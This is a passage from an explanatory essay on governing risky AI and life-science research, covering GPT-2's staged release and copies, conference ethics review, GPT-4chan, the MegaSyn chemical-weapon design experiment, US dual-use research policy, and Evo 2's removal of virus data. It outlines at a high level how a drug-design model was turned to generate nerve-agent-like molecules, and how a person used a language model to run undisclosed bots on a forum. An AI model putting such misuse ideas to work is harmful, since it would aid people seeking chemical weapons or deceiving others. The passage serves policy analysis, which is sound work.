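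Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than the original. His *Addendum*, published after OpenAI had helped him with the tests, compares the two models by perplexity. This is roughly the number of words a model is still choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On one standard test, OpenAI's model scored 8.6 and his scored 109.5. He guessed that his model was no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had not tested it properly before announcing it because, he admitted, he got cold feet once he realised what he might have. He still withheld it because somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would have undermined his message.

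Leahy's restraint therefore prevented very little. His failure is more informative. He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but he had to guess some of the training settings, and the result was far worse. Withholding the training code did make copying harder, at least for a beginner working alone. (Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group that published open language models, and the AI safety company Conjecture, according to the Improve the News Foundation.)

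### Gokaslan and Cohen release theirs

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, had no experience with language models either, but they avoided most of the guesswork. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study fake news. For training data they collected pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had done, and removed duplicates and very short documents. Google gave them about $50,000 worth of computing power, the amount Howard had estimated in February. Their model scored close to OpenAI's on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions but got no answer.

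Gokaslan and colleagues put the model online in August. They thought OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult and requiring specialist knowledge. They reasoned that if two newcomers could replicate the model, many others could too, so withholding it protected nobody. AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, also lists their work as proof that a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have replicated the model.

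This argument holds for attackers who have skill and money, but it is weaker for everyone else. Gokaslan and Cohen were newcomers, but they had $50,000 worth of free computing, another laboratory's code and two Brown faculty members as co-authors. A typical spammer had none of these, and no longer needed them after August. OpenAI could not have kept GPT-2 from a capable adversary, but publishing it may still have made a difference.

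They also argued that defenders needed the model, and the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI found that detectors trained on the output of small models did badly on text from large ones, so defenders needed output from the full model. They could get this without the weights, because OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May. But they needed the weights to study what happens when someone fine-tunes the full model, as the Middlebury researchers had done under their agreement.

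The students' dataset may have helped defenders more than their model did. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* recounts that Facebook used the dataset to develop a language model called RoBERTa. OpenAI built its 95% detector on RoBERTa. In early 2023 the dataset was the most popular of some 20,000 on the AI hosting site Hugging Face, with about 1.2 million downloads in February. Gokaslan attributes its popularity to the fact that OpenAI never released its own dataset.

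### What the delay achieved

OpenAI published the full model in November, but a close copy had been public since August. In practice, the delay therefore lasted about six months, three times the minimum Howard had predicted, and the last two months or so gave no protection. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test of a staged release.

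Some later attempts to withhold a model's weights lasted less than six months. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI and its partners used the time to run the studies, draft a sharing agreement and begin work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an industry and nonprofit group. This work had some value, mostly as knowledge. The detectors were still too unreliable to use on their own, and the studies contain no evidence that websites or newspapers were better defended in November than in February.

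Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, suspects that the delay also backfired. Clark (2024) argues in *Import AI 375* that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Gokaslan and Cohen fit this account, since they gave the missing release as their reason for building a copy. Competition explains other models at least as well, such as the GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that the chipmaker Nvidia trained that summer.

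The number of copies is the wrong measure anyway, because if OpenAI had published everything in February, everybody would have had the original six months earlier and nobody would have needed a copy. Publicity may have mattered more through the attention it drew. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the forum talk about misuse to press coverage of the announcement. That talk had declined by mid-May, so this attention hazard seems to have been small and short-lived.

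The absence of misuse up to August does not by itself show whether OpenAI was right to wait or should have published at once, because the public did not have the full model. The years afterwards are better evidence. If the delay had been what stopped people from misusing GPT-2, they should have started once they could download it. Clark writes that every misuse on the 2019 list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less effect than he had expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use so far, which was churning out low-grade text to make money online.

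Clark is admitting his own mistake, which makes him more believable. He also uses the admission to argue against licences for AI developers, and by 2024 he worked at one, Anthropic. But his account agrees with what OpenAI's monitoring found at the time. The fear was exaggerated for this model, and publishing the model in February would probably have done little harm. OpenAI could not have known this then, and a release would have been irreversible, so waiting six months was a reasonable precaution.

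Clark draws two lessons about forecasting. First, OpenAI asked what a group as skilled as itself could do with the model, but few such groups exist, and most misuse came only after there were tools that anyone could use. Second, OpenAI made claims it had not tested. It ran a study on fake news, but no experiment supported its warning about impersonation.

### The falling cost of a copy

Clark argues more broadly that withholding cannot work when copying keeps getting cheaper. He put the cost of training GPT-2 at up to $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast.

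The price has since fallen further. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported, in a post from 31 January 2026 quoted by the programmer Willison, that he had trained a model that beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on eight rented chips and cost about $73. He estimated that OpenAI's original run had cost about $43,000, so the price had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year. Others have since improved on his method, and METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, mentions that some of the gains came from AI agents working on their own. The software company Apidog gives a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate. These prices cover one successful run by someone who already has a tested recipe, and exclude the work of developing it.

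Karpathy's rate gives an estimate of how long withholding a model delays an attacker. If a model costs P to train today and an attacker can spend B, the attacker has to wait log(P/B) / log(2.5) years. Someone with $1,000 would have to wait about 4 years from 2019 to train GPT-2, and someone with $1 million would have to wait about 5 years to train a model that costs $100 million today. Someone who can already pay the full price does not have to wait. The rate comes from one small model that many people have worked on in public, and it may not hold for larger ones. The formula also assumes that the method is known, as it largely was for GPT-2.

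Cheap replication therefore prevents a laboratory from withholding a model permanently, but withholding can still delay people with little money by a few years. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do with it and on what other laboratories publish. Gokaslan and Cohen did not need OpenAI's training code because the Grover team had published its own. Leahy had seen this problem when he asked for norms that the whole field would accept, and AI conferences have since tried to write some.

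## Review by AI conferences, universities and researchers themselves

Nobody needs a licence to do AI research, so most checks on it come from within the field. A funder can examine a project before it starts, and a conference can examine the finished paper. When someone works alone and publishes online, other researchers can usually only object afterwards.

The GPT-2 affair prompted an early attempt to design such checks. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner and asked them to act as the review panel of an imaginary company. Each group had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, such as a program that finds software flaws automatically, along with its code, training data and finished model. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many participants thought it easier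 to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. A laboratory that spots a danger early can change the design or drop the project before spending much on it, but later it may have to choose between publishing the result and wasting the work. The participants also doubted that one laboratory could hold back a result for more than a few months or years, so a review panel should ask what defenders could do with the delay.

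In a survey of 20 researchers after the dinner, one group thought openness was almost always best, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field. Connor Leahy reached the same conclusion when he withheld his copy of GPT-2. The Partnership's 2021 white paper made six recommendations, including that research leaders consider harmful consequences earlier and commend colleagues who point them out.

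### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University ethics boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. Under US rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A team can therefore often build a surveillance tool from existing data without the approval it would need to test a headset on 20 volunteers.

Stanford created a second kind of board in 2020, the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*. Researchers who apply for a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI must add a statement that describes the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explains how the project's design reduces them. The institute first picks, on merit, the proposals it would like to fund. At least two panel members from different fields then read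 each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and sends some back with questions. The institute releases the money only after the review ends. The panel can recommend against a grant, but the institute has the final say.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent back 16 (39%), including all six large ones. It eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and similar data for environmental work, and admitted that an authoritarian state could use them for surveillance. The team argued that its work added little risk because such states already had the resources to collect their own data, and it promised to work only on sustainability. Panel members replied that naming a misuse does nothing to prevent it, but they approved the proposal without asking the team to respond.

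Stanford Ethics and Society Review reports survey responses from researchers on 23 of the 35 smaller projects. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their design, though the small sample leaves a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. Two of the four described significant changes, including an engineering researcher who was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Some respondents had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate this kind of review, but much weaker evidence that it makes research safer.

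The Stanford panel raised risks that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. Applicants tend to write about familiar problems when left to themselves. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscientists had to list their project's risks when applying for a grant, and most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters that were the ordinary ethics board's responsibility.

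By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, and Stanford HAI (2024) reported that deliberate misuse was a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. One team planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, so the panel began writing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. This case is the best evidence that early review can catch a severe risk, although those involved did not yet know how to manage it.

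The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offered up to $75,000 per project and required a one-page statement. But the panel has power only over researchers who want the grant, so a Stanford professor with other funding, or a student who needs none, can avoid the review.

### From impact statements to a checklist

Many AI researchers publish mainly through conferences, which gives the organisers some influence over the whole field. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues proposed using that influence in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, first posted in 2018). They complained that computing papers routinely praised the benefits of the work and ignored the harms. They wanted peer reviewers, who judge papers before a conference accepts them, to insist that authors discuss both. As a starting point, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant press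 coverage.

They thought reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal that would probably do more harm than good, because nobody is entitled to public money. They thought conferences should still publish harmful papers, but that the field should count a habit of choosing harmful projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as it does plagiarism. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Jack Clark of OpenAI and the defence analyst Paul Scharre went further and argued for withholding papers in rare cases. Scharre's example was a harmful finding that is difficult to make but easy to reproduce. This is a sensible test, because publishing such a finding would give others almost everything they need to reproduce a result that would take them a long time to reach themselves.

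NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, adopted a version of the Hecht proposal in 2020. The organisers were also reacting to criticism of papers from the year before, including one that generated a person's face from a recording of their voice. Authors had to write a "broader impact statement", and reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

The statements averaged about seven sentences, and many authors disliked them. In one survey, a researcher answered, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which includes a question about whether authors have discussed possible harms. It also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from the 22 that the blog Computational Complexity (2021) reports for the first year.

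| Year | Papers in ethics review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13, all with strong technical reviews | 4 rejected on ethical grounds |
| 2021 | 265 flagged out of 9,122 (2.9%) | 8 accepted after changes, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 474 flagged out of 10,858 (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 flagged out of 13,321 (3.8%) | Not reported |

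The last two totals come from NeurIPS (2023). *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers for 2022, so the figures are approximate. The 2021 row excludes a separate datasets track, where the conference rejected one more paper partly on ethical grounds. Rejections were rare elsewhere too. In 2021, NAACL, a conference on language processing, sent 143 of its 1,797 main-track papers to an ethics committee. It conditionally accepted seven papers and eventually rejected one of them, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021).

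The rules in force in 2026 are mild. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist but no impact section, and tells reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically no reason to reject a paper. Reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper for a possible breach of the conference's code of ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on it, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In its call for reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) stressed that this process is not meant to punish anyone. The code rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept.

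### How well conference review finds dangerous papers

In 2021, a conference tested how consistently reviewers flag papers by giving 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags reflected something about the papers. Even so, when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too.

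*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them. Others overlooked work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, which the organisers found only when they searched the submissions for keywords.

The ethics reviewers also had the wrong expertise for judging severe misuse. Of the 105 in 2021, 92 knew about discrimination and bias and 34 about privacy and security, and the conference had no category for biology or weapons. This expertise suited most of the papers, but judging whether a method would help someone make a pathogen takes specialist knowledge that few AI researchers have. The NSA, by contrast, could judge cryptography papers because it used cryptography itself. The ethics reviewers did better where a clear norm already existed. One common problem they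 identified was papers that demonstrated attacks on systems in public use without first warning the people responsible.

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is the most detailed study of how the field handles risky releases, and is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane read ethics reviews from the 2021 conference and found that the reviews mostly changed what authors wrote. One paper described a method for identifying people from how they play chess, and implied that it could work on other behaviour, such as writing style. The chairs asked for a discussion of the dangers, so the authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in harmless settings first. The conference accepted the paper with the method unchanged.

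In another case, ethics reviewers objected that a paper on controlling generated text was too optimistic about fighting misinformation. The authors copied a phrase from the review into their paper, and the conference accepted the paper. At a different conference, authors wrote that their work might contribute to an AI that escapes human control. After a reviewer complained that this lacked nuance, the authors deleted the passage and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact.

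Shevlane traces this to the way conferences work. Authors want reviewers to like their papers, so they avoid discussing controversial risks. One researcher told him that people wrote about climate change because they thought it was expected of them. Reviewers also look at one paper at a time, but most papers add a general technique whose effects depend on what others later combine it with. Backpropagation, the method for adjusting a neural network's weights that underlies modern AI, became widely known through a 1986 paper, and no reviewer could have foreseen what people would do with it decades later.

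Conference organisers' only strong power is to reject a paper, and it is hard to use against the work that worries people most. A paper that greatly advances what AI can do may be dangerous for the same reason that it is good science. For example, OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper partly because it feared speeding up AI progress, and NeurIPS gave that paper a best paper award in 2020.

Shevlane contrasts this with a scheme from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep results on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. The journal *Physical Review* would record when it received a paper, so that the authors kept their claim to the discovery, but delay publication. The scheme removed much of the harm that secrecy does to a researcher's career, which no AI conference has done, but it failed because a French team published the key result elsewhere.

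OpenAI had more control over GPT-3 when it offered the model only through its own servers than it would have had after releasing the weights. The company could judge each use separately and change the rules as it learned. Outsiders could still study the model, though less thoroughly than with the weights. A conference has no comparable control, because its authors do not know who will read a paper or what readers will build with it.

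Supporters of conference review have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Hecht and colleagues expected authors to protest that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make confident predictions about benefits, and that even stock phrases about harm would be better than silence. Another researcher conceded that a single paper may be the wrong place to discuss society, but feared that most people would never do it unless the scientific process required it. Bengio and colleagues said they wanted to educate authors rather than police them. They reported that some authors had made significant improvements, though only 31% of the ethics reviews received a reply from authors.

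These are good arguments for using ethics review to teach researchers to think about misuse. Those researchers may then choose their next project differently, though nobody has measured whether they do. But the arguments don't show that conference review can keep a dangerous result from the public.

### Preprints, hobbyists and GPT-4chan

Even a rejection would often come too late to keep a paper from becoming public. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. If a paper is rejected, its authors can also choose to have the conference's review site display it, marked as rejected. An academic loses some prestige from a rejection, but it doesn't affect someone who never wanted a conference paper.

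In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model called GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, the group Leahy co-founded. The training data was more than three years of posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which is full of racist and sexist abuse. Academics had already published these posts as a research dataset. Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the same board without being identified as bots. He also put the model's weights on the hosting site Hugging Face for anyone to download.

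Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford organised an open letter condemning what Kilcher had done, and several hundred people signed it. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. They objected mainly to the deployment, because the bots had deceived people and added to the abuse on a board with links to white supremacist violence. Liang had been a programme chair at NeurIPS in 2021, when the chairs rejected a paper on ethical grounds, but he had no similar power over Kilcher's work.

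Kilcher called the bots a prank and said that nobody on 4chan had been hurt, since the board was already full of similar messages. He also pointed out that his model beat GPT-J on a standard truthfulness test, which he took as a sign of its research value. His marginal-risk argument is fairly strong for the bots, because a few days of extra abuse changed little on that board. It is weaker for releasing the model's weights, since other people could run the model on forums where such abuse was rare.

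In 2022, Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on 4chan posts, used it to run bots on the forum, and released its weights. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher in Australia, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent. University ethics boards exist to prevent such experiments, so one might well have stopped the bots if he had been working at a university, but it probably wouldn't have reviewed the release of the weights.

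Hugging Face was the only body with any direct control. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment inappropriate but thought the model could help people understand the risks of such models, so the site at first kept it available with some restrictions. It then blocked all downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

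Independent researchers still depend on others. Kilcher needed EleutherAI's model, the academics' dataset and a site to host the result, and any of these suppliers could have set conditions. But conditions on the dataset would also affect people who need it to study online hate, and a host that publishes many thousands of models cannot examine each one closely. Hosts could first check models whose makers describe them as dangerous, which would have caught GPT-4chan but would miss a worse model that a hobbyist released quietly.

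## The toxic-molecule experiment and biology's rules for dangerous research

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse software like its own. The company had spent years building AI models that predict toxicity, always to keep harmful molecules out of medicines, and nobody there had considered the question. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to test how the company's own software could be misused.

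Their program, MegaSyn, generates and scores molecules. It normally rewards a molecule for its predicted effect on a disease and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For the experiment, they reversed the penalty so toxic molecules scored higher, and steered the program towards substances like the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data, and many new molecules that the model rated as more toxic than the known ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the experiment required some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac.

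The team made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. In 2022 they and two co-authors published a short paper that left out details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers could see. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides, Ekins recalls that the conference's hosts, a Swiss government laboratory for protection against such weapons, approved the text before he submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more details. These reviewers were stricter than those at AI conferences usually are, and the Swiss laboratory knew the subject, but they could only remove details (a data hazard, in Bostrom's terms). The idea itself was the point of the paper, and newspapers around the world soon reported it.

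### How far a design is from a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. She told Scientific American that new rules could be premature until someone showed that the software helped to develop weapons. In an essay for Asimov Press, *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil listed some of the obstacles. A candidate molecule may be unstable or evaporate too easily, and someone has to find the raw materials and a way to manufacture it. Bassil pointed out that the same obstacles help to explain why AI had not produced miracle cures.

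The toxicity scores are also uncertain. One of the scoring models was trained on pesticides, drugs and other chemicals quite unlike the new molecules, and such models tend to be least reliable on unfamiliar material. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, rightly notes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but not that any of the model's candidates were poisonous.

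There is also a marginal-risk objection. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, mocked the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons, "as if we didn’t already have enough of them". Anyone who wants a nerve agent can already read about several, and the difficult part is making one. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins, replied in effect that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme. That is a reasonable worry about a state with chemists and a factory, but it says little about a lone amateur. (Later trials have tested more directly whether AI helps novices with the practical steps.)

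Publication got the warning to people who could use it. In his slides, Ekins lists talks with White House officials and at a chemical-weapons workshop in The Hague, as well as a phone call from the FBI. Companies also approached him with business ideas. He now asks whether the experiment should have happened at all, and recommends weighing the risks and benefits before starting such work.

Nobody had required him to do so. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for the company's software, so a funder had some influence. But the special conditions on federal money for dangerous biology applied to organisms and the toxins they produce, not to synthetic chemicals such as VX.

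### The 1918 virus and the bird flu papers

Those conditions came out of two disputes over influenza. In 2005 Terrence Tumpey and colleagues published a reconstruction of the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, the researchers added a note late in the paper's revision saying that "historical curiosity" had driven the work, but that its fundamental purpose was to help protect the public from future pandemics. The late addition started an argument about whether the benefit was real or an afterthought.

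The motive mattered because a public-health benefit can justify a risk that curiosity alone might not, though the motive did not change how dangerous the virus was. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, unanimously endorsed publication so that other scientists could check the findings and work on treatments.

Six years later the board was less willing. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached similar conclusions at about the same time. People caught wild H5N1 only from birds, but *Dual-use decision making* gives its fatality rate as 59%, so a version that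 spread between people could have been devastating.

The US government had paid for both projects, yet the board examined them only after the researchers had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that in December 2011 the board advised that the journals publish the papers without the full methods and that only authorised researchers get the details. In January 2012 flu scientists began a 60-day moratorium on the experiments. Many scientists resisted the board's advice, and the board reversed it later that year after seeing revised manuscripts.

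By the time the board stepped in, the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had announced his result. Two teams had the result, so silencing one would not have been enough. Withholding the methods could still have slowed anyone trying to copy the work, but it could not have prevented a laboratory accident. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observe that the debate in biology largely shifted from deliberate misuse to safety. A list of molecules on a computer cannot infect anyone, so the toxic-molecule experiment did not pose one of the risks that biology's rules guard against.

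### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

US policy then moved the review earlier. Rules issued in 2012, 2014 and 2017 required funders and universities to check, before and during a project, for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science work that someone could directly misuse with serious consequences. In May 2024 the White House combined these rules in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which also covered pathogens that researchers make more likely to cause a pandemic.

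Much of the 2024 policy relied on lists. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that a project fell into the first category only if it involved a listed organism or toxin and was likely to produce a listed outcome, such as greater transmissibility or virulence. The policy addressed computer models only through voluntary guidance. A National Academies workshop addressed this gap in April 2025, because rules written for physical laboratories were little help in judging the results of computational work.

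The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which called for a new policy and suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. The NIH director's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

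The new policy drops the list of organisms. It forbids federal funding for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. Under these rules, the US government probably could not fund the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus or the H5N1 experiments.

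For work that only might fall under the ban, the policy sets out this procedure:

1. The lead researcher checks every proposal against the definition and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If the work might qualify, the researcher and a review group at the university write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The group must have at least five members with relevant expertise.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan to prevent any prohibited outcome.
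4. A single national body of officials and experts examines the material and advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The agency makes the decision.
5. The university checks a funded project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.
6. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

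The procedure depends heavily on its first step. A researcher who sees no danger will say so in good faith, and the review may end there. Ekins and his colleagues had worked on toxicity for years, and even on an Ebola project, yet they wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". To catch such mistakes, the policy requires agencies to look for cases that researchers missed. The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

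The national body was due by 18 October 2026, and the agencies' guidance for universities by 17 November. The 2025 suspensions continue until the new system is in place. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, reports 40 suspended projects. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

Even scientists who want tighter rules fear that vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The tuberculosis projects support the complaint that the rules cover too much research, though a suspension is temporary and the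 national body could still clear the projects.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even if someone uses it to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. For AI, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a ban on funding.

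This boundary follows the same reasoning as the objection to the toxic-molecule experiment, that designing something is far from making it. It keeps much harmless modelling free of paperwork. But a published design is also available to people who will never apply for a federal grant. If Ekins and Urbina repeated their experiment now, the policy would exempt it both because it involved synthetic chemicals and because it was done entirely on a computer.

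### Language models as dual-use research of concern

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, proposed in 2023 that powerful generative AI research, including work on large language models, should count as DURC. They took seven categories of experiment that the NSABB had drawn up in 2007 and looked for a counterpart to each. Four of them show how the translation works:

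| A biology experiment that | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps people produce disinformation, deepfakes or cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or makes a vaccine less effective | Outpaces defences such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Is so cheap that more people can misuse it |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes people and whole professions more dependent on AI |

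They did not want to prohibit the research. They recommended standard tests for deliberate abuse, trials by independent testers who try to make a model misbehave, and publication of the results alongside the model. They wanted watermarks on machine-written text and clear rules for dividing responsibility among developers, suppliers and users. They also expected the label to have symbolic value, by helping politicians see that this technology affects the whole of society.

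The recommended tests are sensible, but they don't need the biological categories, which apply poorly to AI. Unlike an experiment that widens a virus's range of hosts, a model that is cheap to use is neither rare nor easy to recognise, and nearly every capable model would fit most rows in the table. GPT-2 would have fitted the first row in 2019, and OpenAI's fears about it turned out to be exaggerated. A reviewer can't use a category to decide which models to worry about if it contains both GPT-2 and a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Imperiale and Casadevall made the same complaint about biology, where they thought the dual-use label had failed to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny.

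Biology's lists were clear but left out anything new, which is one reason to judge risk directly, as the 2026 policy does. The dispute over that policy shows that this approach makes it harder for researchers to tell in advance whether a rule covers their work, even in a field where they can name the organism and the intended change. The developer of a general AI model has no single organism or change to name and may learn what the model can do only after training, so an application written beforehand would give reviewers little to judge.

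Models built for one scientific purpose are easier to judge. A reviewer can ask whether a drug-design program would work as well for designing toxic molecules, as the Stanford panel did when a team there proposed to predict the toxicity of chemicals. Rules for such models could list capabilities instead of organisms, as *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) does for biology. This approach keeps some of the clarity of a list of organisms, but other rules would have to cover ordinary chatbots.

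Enforcement is a bigger problem for the proposal than classification. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that DURC rules work mainly through government funding, while private companies pay for most large language models. They also expect strict rules to burden small or little-known teams most, because those teams would struggle to comply. Perversely, a university group with a modest federal grant could end up filling in the forms while a large company and an anonymous hobbyist did not.

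Biology has a narrower version of the same gap. A university that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research under the 2026 policy, including privately funded projects. Institutions without such money are only strongly encouraged to do the same, and the White House accepts that stopping everyone would take new legislation. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes a similar gap in the rules for companies that make DNA to order. But separate federal regulations control who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who pays for the work. A hobbyist who wanted to alter one of these pathogens would need the organism, a laboratory and practical skill, and could break the law just by having the organism.

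Grinbaum and Adomaitis would give this difference less weight. They prefer biology to nuclear energy as a model for AI partly because uranium is scarce and closely watched, whereas the equipment for a biological attack is cheap and widely available. They have a fair point about cost, but someone still has to obtain and grow a pathogen, and each step gives suppliers or police a chance to notice. Yannic Kilcher needed no controlled material to make GPT-4chan. For a model that handles dangerous biology, the nearest equivalent is the training data, which a developer can choose to leave out.

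## Evo 2 and the withholding of virus data

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research centre in California, released an AI model of DNA called Evo 2. Arc published the weights, the code and the training data. Before training, however, the developers had removed data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants.

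Evo 2 is a genome language model. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, written A, C, G and T, and the model learns to predict the next letter from the ones before it, as GPT-2 did with words. Brian Hie, one of the developers, compared it to autocomplete in an interview with Stanford University (2025). To predict well, the model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in DNA, such as where genes begin and end and which changes rarely survive. If it gives a mutated gene a much lower probability than the normal version, the mutation is more likely to be harmful. It can also extend a piece of DNA with new letters, so it can be used to design new sequences.

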